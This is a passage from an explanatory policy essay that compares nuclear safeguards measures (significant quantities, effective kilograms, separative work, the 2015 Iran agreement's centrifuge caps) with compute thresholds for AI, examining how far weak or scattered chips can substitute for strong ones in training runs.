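| 19.75 percent | 197.5 kg | 2.6 | 39 |
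| 20 percent | 200 kg | 8 | 40 |
| 90 percent | 900 kg | 36 | 810 |

The number of significant quantities in a tonne of uranium triples when its enrichment crosses 20 percent, while the number of effective kilograms hardly changes. Effective kilograms are closer to the physics near that line, where the difficulty of making a weapon changes gradually.

In this range, critical mass also varies roughly as the inverse square of enrichment. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues give critical masses of about 400 kg at 20 percent and 28 kg at 90 percent in the same surroundings. Critical mass falls by a factor of 14 as enrichment rises by a factor of 4.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.8. This is much steeper than the rough inverse proportionality they describe. Hafstad's 1954 export formula had an exponent of 1.7. In effective kilograms the two critical masses come to 16 and 23, fairly close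 for such different materials. Effective kilograms are a poor measure of weapon potential at low enrichment, because they give some weight to uranium below 6 percent, which has no fast critical mass. It is still reasonable for inspectors to count this uranium, because it could be enriched.

The IAEA model agreement uses effective kilograms to limit routine inspections. A site that holds or handles no more than five effective kilograms, which is two tonnes of uranium at 5 percent but only about 6 kg at 90 percent, gets at most one routine inspection a year. Above that amount, the ceiling for plants that handle plutonium or uranium above 5 percent is 30√E inspector-days a year, or 450 if that is greater, where E is the inventory or the yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. For other plants, apart from reactors and sealed stores, the ceiling is 100 + 0.4√E inspector-days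 a year.

The larger fuel plant in the earlier example handles 1,000 tonnes a year at 4 percent, so E is 1,600 and the ceiling is 116 inspector-days. For a plutonium plant with the same E, the ceiling would be 1,200. The agreement draws a sharp line here at 5 percent enrichment, rather than 20. Because of the square root, splitting a large plant's material between two plants raises the total ceiling.

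Countries must also notify the agency before they export more than one effective kilogram, whether in one shipment or in several smaller ones to the same country within three months. A matching rule covers imports. If the threshold applied only to each shipment, a country could send any amount in small parcels without notice.

A country can ask the agency to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium across all its laboratories. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts by its uranium-235 content. Below 20 percent, it counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. The two formulas give the same result at exactly 20 percent. A country that used the whole exemption on uranium of a single enrichment could exempt about 80 kg at 5 percent, 5 kg at 20 percent or 1.1 kg at 90 percent.

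Adding up chips by total processing performance (TPP) does not discount weaker units the way effective kilograms do. TPP is the score that US export rules use for a chip, calculated by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. If one chip has 18 times the TPP of another, 18 of the slower chips have the same total as one of the faster. Uranium at 90 percent is also 18 times as enriched as uranium at 5 percent, but it takes 324 tonnes of the 5 percent uranium to match one tonne of the 90 percent uranium in effective kilograms.

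Full credit is right for chips only if 18 slow chips can do the work of one fast chip. If the slow chips lost half their speed waiting for one another, it would take 36 of them, which is still far fewer than 324. The actual loss is an engineering question and may depend on the task. A rule can add up weak units without treating them as equal to strong ones, as the nuclear formula does, but that formula's exponent comes from the physics of neutrons, and there is no reason to expect the same one for chips.

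### Guards and categories

Rules for guarding nuclear material combine enrichment and mass in another way. Suppliers' guidelines for nuclear exports call for protection consistent with IAEA recommendations, in particular a document known as INFCIRC/225. It sorts fresh uranium, meaning uranium that hasn't been in a reactor, into Categories I (the most strictly guarded) to III by enrichment and by kilograms of uranium-235:

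| Enrichment | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| 10 to just under 20 percent | never | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Above natural to just under 10 percent | never | never | 10 kg or more |

Quantity affects the category in every row, but in the lower rows only up to a modest amount. Above that, the category depends only on enrichment. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 in 5 percent fuel puts a site in Category III, and so does ten tonnes. This is the closest the nuclear rules come to the third premise.

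Safeguards are meant to detect diversion by a government, which might have centrifuges or be able to build them, while site guards are there to stop thieves, who would probably have to use the uranium as they found it. A ceiling on the importance of low-enriched uranium therefore makes more sense against thieves, provided that no realistic amount of it could make a weapon directly. This is safe to assume for ordinary reactor fuel, but much less so for uranium enriched to just below 20 percent. Guards also need to act before a thief has a whole SQ, and Category I begins at a fifth of one.

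### Is the figure too large?

The main criticism of the SQ is that countries can make weapons with much less. In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called for cutting the values by a factor of about eight, to about 1 kg for plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, made the group's case that the values were out of date. Cochran repeated the proposal for both materials in 2005 and called the existing values technically indefensible.

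Others share the concern to some degree. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA value, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues find Cochran and Paine convincing, at least for governments with advanced weapons programmes. The SQ for low-enriched uranium also has a weakness at the top of the enrichment range, where a loss that inspectors count as one SQ could become three SQs of highly enriched uranium. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of 20 percent uranium, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, would yield 79 to 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium after further enrichment.

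Some critics think the values are too high for some materials, which get too little attention, and too low for others, which face needlessly tight accounting. If so, a uniform cut would make the second problem worse. The agency could instead revise the values material by material, which might save money at some plants and cost more at others.

Defenders treat the SQ as a planning figure. The advisers who proposed the values in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, and the agency accepted them as such. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues value the SQ because governments have already accepted it as a common reference point, and because using it doesn't require guessing how skilled a particular country's weapon designers are.

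They object to careless use of the significant quantity (SQ). In 2012 a White House blog post said that more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium removed from various countries was enough for 16 bombs, apparently by dividing 400 by 25. But the 25 kg in an SQ counts only the uranium-235, and some of the material was enriched to only about 36 percent. If all of it had been enriched to that level, 400 kg would have contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or fewer than six SQs.

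Although the SQ is a planning figure, Moore estimates that halving it for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, which the agency, chronically short of money, would struggle to pay for. He thinks that if enough plutonium for a weapon could go missing under the current values, governments should at least recognise the gap. At the largest plants, though, measurement error is a bigger obstacle than the value of the SQ. If the agency cut the plutonium SQ to 1 kg, the 246 kg that accounting might miss at a large reprocessing plant would count as 246 SQs instead of about 30, but inspectors would be no better at finding it.

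## Enriching weak material, and chips as centrifuges

The premise that no amount of weak uranium makes a bomb holds only if the owner cannot enrich it further. An enrichment plant can turn a large amount of uranium enriched to 5 percent into a small amount of much more highly enriched uranium and a lot of waste. The work of its centrifuges adds up much as the work of chips does.

### Separative work

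An enrichment plant separates uranium feed into a product with a higher share of uranium-235 than the feed and tails with a lower share. A single centrifuge changes the enrichment only slightly, so engineers connect many in a cascade. Each stage has many machines side by side to handle more gas, and passes its richer gas to the next stage.

It isn't obvious how to measure the work of one machine. The rise in enrichment won't do, because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* points out, a centrifuge full of one pure isotope enriches nothing, although it runs exactly as it would with a mixture. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this in 1941 by giving every kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its enrichment:

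V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here x is the enrichment as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope, so the tails have a value as well. Separative work is the value that the plant adds:

separative work = P × V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

P, W and F are the weights of product, tails and feed in kilograms. The result is in separative work units (SWU).

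Suppose a plant makes a kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.5 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, leaving 0.3 percent in the tails. The uranium-235 going in has to equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the plant needs 10.22 kg of feed and produces 9.22 kg of tails. The values are 2.78 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, and the formula gives about 6.2 SWU.

The same formula gives about 193 SWU for a kilogram at 90 percent. Most of that work comes early, as the route to that one kilogram shows:

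| Enrichment reached | Uranium-238 per kg of uranium-235 | Uranium still in process | SWU spent | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 140 kg | 218 kg | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 percent | 21 kg | 23.6 kg | 147 | 76 percent |
| 20 percent | 4 kg | 4.6 kg | 177 | 92 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.1 kg | 1 kg | 193 | 100 percent |

(The intermediate rows assume that the later steps return their leftovers, at natural enrichment, to the feed.) Enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238, and the plant has removed about 85 percent of it by the time the uranium reaches 4.5 percent. Ordinary reactor fuel has already had well over half of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, and uranium at the legal line of 20 percent has had nearly all of it.

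Separative work adds up over machines. A plant's capacity is the sum of what its centrifuges can do, less some losses, and engineers state it in SWU per year, as in an example from an MIT class note of a plant with a capacity of 1 million. The total has the same form as the total FLOP of a training run:

total SWU = number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year × years

Three times as many centrifuges can make up for each one doing a third as much work. Even a much less efficient technology can produce the same uranium. Gaseous diffusion, an older method that pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, uses roughly 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, compared with 50 to 60 for modern centrifuges. If a rule limited only the strength of each centrifuge, owners could therefore get around it by using more centrifuges, just as they could get around a limit on the speed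 of each chip by using more chips.

### What a chip corresponds to

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares chips to yellowcake, the concentrated ore that miners produce, and training to enrichment in the main text of its appendix on uranium. A footnote corrects this by comparing chips to centrifuges, data to the material being enriched, and data centres to enrichment plants. The footnote's analogy is better, because yellowcake goes into the plant and comes out as something else, while a chip is still a chip after a training run.

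| Enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Data |
| Centrifuge | Chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Separative work, in SWU | Compute, in FLOP |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model |

If chips are like centrifuges, any one of them is harmless, and the concern is how much capacity someone has in total. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead advises treating chips like enriched uranium, which would mean guarding each one as dangerous material.

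The match is loose at the bottom of the table. A country that gives away enriched uranium has less of it, but a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that anyone holding it can copy. The computing-power paper finds no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing a model's weights. It argues that published knowledge about weapon design has often not been enough to get a country a bomb, whereas published weights would let somebody with moderate expertise skip the training compute altogether. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so trained models would still need protection even under a perfect cap on chips.

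Chips keep some importance after training, because a model needs them to run and their number limits how many copies can work at once, whereas centrifuges are no longer needed once the uranium is enriched. Chips also have to exchange data throughout a training run. How well weak chips combine depends on how fast they can do this, which the SWU formula does not cover.

### The caps in the Iran agreement

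Nuclear controls have long covered machines as well as material. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of both to countries that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* draws on this in proposing a treaty that would require countries to accept safety and security rules before building up large amounts of compute.

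The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) went further and put numbers on the machines. Its formal name is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. *Annex I*, on the website of the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, sets out the nuclear limits:

| What the agreement limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
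| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060, all of the IR-1 type | 10 years |
| Centrifuges at the underground Fordow site | 1,044 IR-1s, with no uranium | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, or the equivalent | 15 years |

The type of centrifuge matters as much as the number. Iran's newer IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges are estimated to be three to five times as strong as the IR-1, so 5,060 of them would have done the work of roughly 15,000 to 25,000 IR-1s. By specifying both the model and the number, the negotiators capped total separative work without stating a figure in SWU. In chip terms, they combined a quality threshold for each machine with a quantity threshold for all of them.

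They also restricted the supply of replacements. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two thirds of its total. The surplus went into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring, and Iran could take out an IR-1 only to replace a broken one. It could build new IR-1s only if the spares fell to 500, and then no faster than the old ones were failing. For 20 years Iran was to give inspectors an inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, the parts of a centrifuge that spin, and let them monitor the equipment used to make those parts. Monitoring that equipment is like having a chip agreement cover the machines in chip factories.

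A ceiling on enrichment would have been weak on its own. By the calculation above, producing 3.67 percent uranium takes about 73 percent of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent, so a large stock of it would have contained most of the work that the cap on machines was meant to limit. The 300 kg limit on the stock dealt with this. The gas is about two thirds uranium by weight, so 300 kg holds about 200 kg of uranium and 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. The agreement did allow Iran to receive 19.75 percent uranium for a research reactor, but only about 5 kg at a time, and only after inspectors had verified that Iran had made the previous batch into fuel or targets for irradiation.

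No such limit applied to natural uranium hexafluoride, which Iran could produce and stockpile freely, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. This gap mattered less than it might seem, because no separative work has gone into natural uranium and a country with few centrifuges can enrich it only slowly.

### What became of it

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) judges that the agreement "effectively is no longer in force". The United States left in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions. From July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding some of the limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring the agreement required. France, Germany and the United Kingdom then used a clause that restored the earlier United Nations sanctions on September 27, 2025. China, Iran and Russia dispute that the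 three had the right to do so.

The restored resolutions are stricter on paper than the agreement was, since they prohibit Iranian enrichment outright, as Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* explains. By then, Iran's enriched uranium was at 48 times the agreed limit, according to the three European governments' figure reported in bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*.

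Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the bombing began. The agency withdrew its inspectors after the strikes, and Israel and the United States began a second campaign on February 28, 2026, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

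Talks since then have returned to the two things the old caps covered, enrichment machines and the stock of enriched uranium. In October 2026 the US vice president, JD Vance, demanded a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity. In November the talks stalled over the stock, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

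Caps on machines can work. Iran took the centrifuges out, and inspectors could count them and detected the breaches. The political bargain that gave Iran a reason to comply is what failed. Still, the 10-year limit on centrifuges would have run out in January 2026 even if everybody had kept to it. A cap on machines lasts only as long as their owner accepts it or someone enforces it, whereas reactor fuel stays below the 6 percent floor for a fast critical mass whatever its owner wants.

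### Does AI have anything like fissile material?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in an online magazine, rejects the comparison altogether. It describes the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", which works because a chain reaction requires plutonium or enriched uranium. It argues that AI has "no counterpart" to these materials. Compute comes closest, it says, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, the few firms that dominate chip-making will eventually lose their lead, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

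This is right about material. A chip has no property like fissility, and a model, which is the better counterpart to enriched uranium, is much easier to copy. But the article also describes nuclear technology as dependent on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Enriched uranium is a manufactured product, scarce mainly because separative work is scarce. Iran had plenty of natural uranium, and the 2015 negotiators fought over machines that Iran had learned to build for itself. So nuclear control already had to deal with equipment that countries can smuggle, copy and improve.

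In some ways, chips look easier to control than centrifuges. The computing-power paper cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers restrict, while some steps in making chips depend on a single company. AI Frontiers is probably right that this won't last forever. It also accepts that export controls can gain time, which is much of what they achieved with centrifuges.

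The comparison is more mixed on detection. Both the computing-power paper and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argue that the nuclear comparison is weaker because chips aren't radioactive and so are harder to spot at a border. But new rotor tubes aren't radioactive either. Under the agreement, inspectors numbered and counted them, and somebody could do the same with chips. A centrifuge plant that has run does leave traces of enriched uranium that inspectors can find, while a data centre leaves nothing comparable, though a large one is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

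The article's point about generality is harder to answer. Centrifuges separate isotopes and do little else, so Iran gave up few other uses when it put two thirds of its centrifuges in storage. Hospitals, banks and film studios use chips, as do developers of dangerous models. A national cap on chips would therefore disrupt far more other work, and there would be hundreds of thousands or millions of chips to count, mostly in private hands.

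AI Frontiers also argues that a nuclear weapon has a binary value, because a country either has one or doesn't, while the value of AI rises continuously with performance. Centrifuge capacity is continuous too, and no physical law sets the limit at 5,060 centrifuges. But the negotiators had a fixed relation between work and product. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent, with 0.3 percent tails, takes 193 SWU. Better centrifuges make each SWU cheaper but don't reduce the number required. The only way to reduce the work is to use more uranium. For reactor fuel at 4.5 percent, leaving 0.3 percent in the tails instead of 0.2 percent cuts the work from 7.7 to 6.2 SWU per kilogram but raises the feed from 8.4 to 10.2 kg.

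Compute has no such constant. Better chips make each FLOP cheaper, and better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP needed to reach a given capability. A cap on compute therefore gets looser every year unless somebody lowers it, while a cap on separative work would mean the same thing in 30 years as it does today.

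## How far weak chips add up to strong ones

The fourth premise is that an AI system's capability depends on total compute, summed over its chips. The chips in a training run all adjust the same model, so they must exchange data, and the time they spend waiting for it reduces the total. Weak chips can replace strong ones only to the extent that engineers can keep that waiting short.

### Dividing one model among many chips

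Training repeats one step thousands or millions of times. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of text, measure its errors, work out how changing each parameter would reduce them, and update the parameters. The list of proposed changes is the gradient. Large models don't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. They take up 671 GB at one byte each, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory.

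Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the usual ways of dividing the work among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients so every copy makes the same update. In tensor parallelism, chips share the calculations inside each layer and exchange partial results many times per step. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and each chip passes its results to the next.

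Large runs combine these methods. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s using all three, plus a fourth that splits up long texts. Links between chips in one server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, while links between servers carry tens, so engineers keep tensor parallelism inside the server and use the slower links for methods that send less data.

### Computing time and communication time

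If chips compute and communicate in turn, then:

step time = computing time + communication time

Adding chips shortens computing time, but communication time falls only if the links get faster or the chips send less.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where communication takes most of the time. Three clusters, connected by links of 1 gigabit per second, each train a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters. To average their gradients once, they send about 533 GB over each link, which takes 1.18 hours. If they do this only once every 500 steps, at one second a step, they compute for about eight minutes and then wait for more than an hour, so the chips are busy about a tenth of the time.

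Developers can communicate less often, compress what they send, and send it while the chips work on the next steps. In this example, tenfold compression cuts the transfer to about seven minutes, which fits inside the eight minutes of computing if the two overlap. Qi and colleagues combined these techniques to train a model with 107 billion parameters over 1-gigabit links, 357 times as fast as ordinary gradient averaging would have been. That method is poorly suited to such slow links, so the speed-up doesn't show that the run matched a normal cluster.

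DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces how often groups of chips communicate. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups then combine their accumulated changes. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need to keep its chips busy half the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed about 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps needed 4.3. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that a newer variant, used to train a model with 5 billion parameters in two data centres, needs 3 gigabits per second to keep chips busy 90 percent of the time, compared with 183 for ordinary data parallelism.

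A rich company can buy faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each batch takes nearly five seconds to process. Exchanging gradients takes about 0.22 seconds, so the run would be only about 5 percent longer even if computation stopped during each exchange. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

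### No critical mass

Charles and colleagues also measured how performance changes with compute. They trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so doubling the parameters roughly quadrupled the compute. They judged each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. With ordinary training, the loss fell from 3.485 for the smallest model to 2.326 at 2.4 billion parameters and 2.090 at 10 billion. They fitted this curve to the models up to 2.4 billion:

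loss = 18.1 × parameters^−0.095

Each quadrupling of compute therefore cuts the loss by about 6 percent. The largest model did slightly worse than the curve predicts, but extra compute lowered the loss at every model size, with no sudden drops.

Adding more uranium metal enriched below 6 percent never starts a fast chain reaction, but adding a weak chip to a training run always adds a little computing power, as long as the developer can keep it in use. A limit on total compute therefore has to come from a judgment about which AI abilities are dangerous.

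However, loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, might still appear over a fairly narrow range of compute. Because that range would depend on the data and training methods, it would be a poor substitute for a critical mass.

The same experiments measured the effect of communicating rarely. Copies that train separately drift apart, and combining them reduces quality somewhat. With eight copies and an exchange every 30 steps, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than with ordinary training for the smallest model, but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. On the fitted curve, a developer could make up the 1.1 percent with about 25 percent more compute. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training on the larger models.

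Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) is more pessimistic, estimating from the same data that going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of a single cluster. This is a long extrapolation, since Charles and colleagues never tested more than eight groups, and the penalty in their results shrank as the models grew. Even if the factor is six, somebody with enough weak chips could still make up the difference.

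### How many H20s make an H100?

The exchange rate between two chips depends on what limits the work. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to fit under the US limits on the performance of each chip. Its published specifications are unusual because its arithmetic is slow and its memory is fast:

| | H20 | H100 | H20s needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | 6.7 |
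| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,824 | 6.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | about 3,300 GB/s | 0.8 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 0.8 |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1 |
| Power | 400 W | 700 W | |

Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast chips can process large batches of text in training. A developer would need 6.7 H20s to match each H100, and the H20s would use 2,680 watts instead of 700. Communication between chips needn't widen this gap, since each H20 has links as fast as an H100's.

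The speed of reading memory often limits how fast a trained model writes an answer, because the chips must read all the parameters from memory for each new token. For a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, an H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read them and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter. An H100 takes 21 milliseconds to read them, so the H20 is faster at this task.

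Serving many users together changes the result, because a chip reads the parameters from memory once for all of them but does separate arithmetic for each. With about 45 users at once, the two chips are equally fast. With 300, the H20 takes about 142 milliseconds per token and the H100 still takes about 21, a ratio of 6.7 again. These figures leave out the stored data for each conversation (the KV cache), which the chips also read from memory and which would favor the H20. The exchange rate for the same two chips and the same model therefore ranges from 0.8 to 6.7.

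Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a similar product, the Ascend 950DT. According to Epoch AI, it has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and about the same memory bandwidth. Huawei also sells a version with slower memory, the 950PR, for reading the user's prompt, a stage that needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic.

Some training depends on memory too. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, and writing the attempts takes more chip time than learning from them. If a developer's H100s spent half their time on each kind of work, replacing them would take an average of about 3.7 H20s per H100. A single score such as TPP is a fair guide for runs dominated by arithmetic but can badly understate a chip with fast memory.

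### Slow links and slow chips in practice

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known model trained on restricted chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about two months. The H800, made for China under an earlier version of the US limits, matches the H100's arithmetic speed, but its links run at 400 GB a second instead of 900. According to Avraham and colleagues, DeepSeek worked around the slower links by leaving out tensor parallelism. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek also limited how many servers each token could involve.

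With 37 billion parameters active per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the AI Act's threshold. The model was strong for its time. But the H800 is slow only in its connections to other chips, so the run is good evidence about training over slow connections and weak evidence about training on chips that compute slowly.

Google's training of Gemini 2.5 is better evidence that chips with slower arithmetic can be combined to train a frontier model. Google used TPU v5p chips, which are about half as fast as an H100, in groups of 8,960. It designed the chips, the links and the software to work together, which most owners of weak chips can't do. Still, frontier developers evidently haven't needed the fastest chip available.

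### Huawei's large systems

Huawei applies the same idea to chips that it makes under US sanctions. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable product joins 72 chips in one rack. The chip figures that Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, collected allow a comparison:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia 72-chip rack |
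|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 Ascend 910C | 72 B200 |
| Total speed, 16-bit | 289 quadrillion operations/s | 162 quadrillion operations/s |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power used by the chips | 269 kW | 72 kW |
| Link speed per chip | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

On paper, Huawei's system is 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's rack, but it has 5.3 times as many chips and uses 3.7 times the power. Each operation therefore takes about twice as much electricity. The power figures leave out switches, cooling and other processors. Nvidia's rack uses a slightly faster version of the B200, so the real gap in speed is a little smaller.

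The 910C's rated speed is 76 percent of an H100's, but Blablová and Rahman report that it reached about 60 percent in DeepSeek's tests. At that speed, a developer needs about 1.7 of them to match one H100, instead of 1.3.

Huawei scheduled its next system, the far larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the fourth quarter of 2026. Its 8,192 Ascend 950 chips have about 17 times the combined speed of a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's B300s at the 4-bit precision often used for running models, but there are 114 times as many of them. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, called the design "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines", according to Fortune (2025). Huawei projects that it will outperform Nvidia's later NVL144 system in compute, memory and bandwidth (Caixin Global, 2025).

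Huawei's 8,192-chip system can be called one machine only with some qualification. All the chips in Nvidia's rack, and in the CloudMatrix 384, can send data at full speed at the same time, but Epoch AI explains that the chips in Huawei's larger system can't. That system has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods, and distant chips have to share links that may be congested. Huawei's figure of 1 TB per second per chip is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, so it doesn't measure how fast data reaches a distant chip.

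Nvidia's customers face a similar drop at the edge of each rack, where the speed per chip falls from 900 to 100 GB per second. Good software can keep most traffic local in both designs. Mixture-of-experts models suit Huawei's system fairly well, because the chips exchange huge numbers of tiny messages and the bandwidth of each link matters less. Epoch AI thinks the larger system could narrow the gap in practice, but found too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that the gap closes.

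### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, from decentralised training, in which many contributors supply the chips and nobody is in central control. People often confuse the two. The internet projects are closer to decentralised training, and they test the premise under the worst conditions.

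Covenant-72B is a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run, and at least 70 participants contributed. On average, about 17 participants supplied updates in each round, each with at least eight B200 chips. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, compressed more than 146-fold, over ordinary internet connections. The chips were therefore busy about 94.5 percent of the time, if only the waits for exchanges between participants count as idle time.

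Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two centrally trained models of similar size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent, against 65.5 for K2 from the LLM360 project and 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6 percent against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2. The training data differed and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is a rough comparison with old models. The run used B200s, which are very fast chips, so it tested training over slow links between strong machines.

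Pluralis-8B comes closer to a test of weak chips. The company Pluralis trained it over 40 days in 2026, mainly on consumer graphics cards belonging to 330 contributors, who joined and left throughout. Each contributor held only some of the model's layers, and Pluralis compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold. Avraham and colleagues report 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralised H100 system per unit of compute, and a final loss close to that of a centralised run. Their figures imply about 22 percent utilisation, against 34 percent for the centralised system. In this run, 1.6 FLOP of scattered weak hardware was therefore equivalent to 1 FLOP in a good cluster.

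A distributed run can lose more quality than its utilisation suggests. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a run across three different supercomputers in which communication added only 6 percent overhead. The resulting model had a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a centralised run (perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better). That corresponds to about 6 percent higher loss, which is worse than any result in the tables of Charles and colleagues. The experiment used one small model and exchanged updates only every 1,000 steps, so it may be weak evidence about large runs.

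All these runs are tiny by frontier standards. For the language models below whose size and training text are public, the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens gives an estimate. The comparison is with Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

| Run | Where | Training FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Internet | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times as much |
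| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as much |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One cluster | 3.3 × 10^24 | 150 times as much |

Epoch AI's 2025 article on internet training concludes that the technique could work at frontier scale but that collecting enough chips would be difficult. The compute used in internet runs has been growing about 20-fold a year and that used in frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends held, the gap would close in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project, is the largest shared computing project so far, and its peak speed would have allowed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's would allow about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin pays its participants directly.

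Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. It makes spreading a run over several clusters easier, which matters for limits on each cluster.

### Failures, order and software

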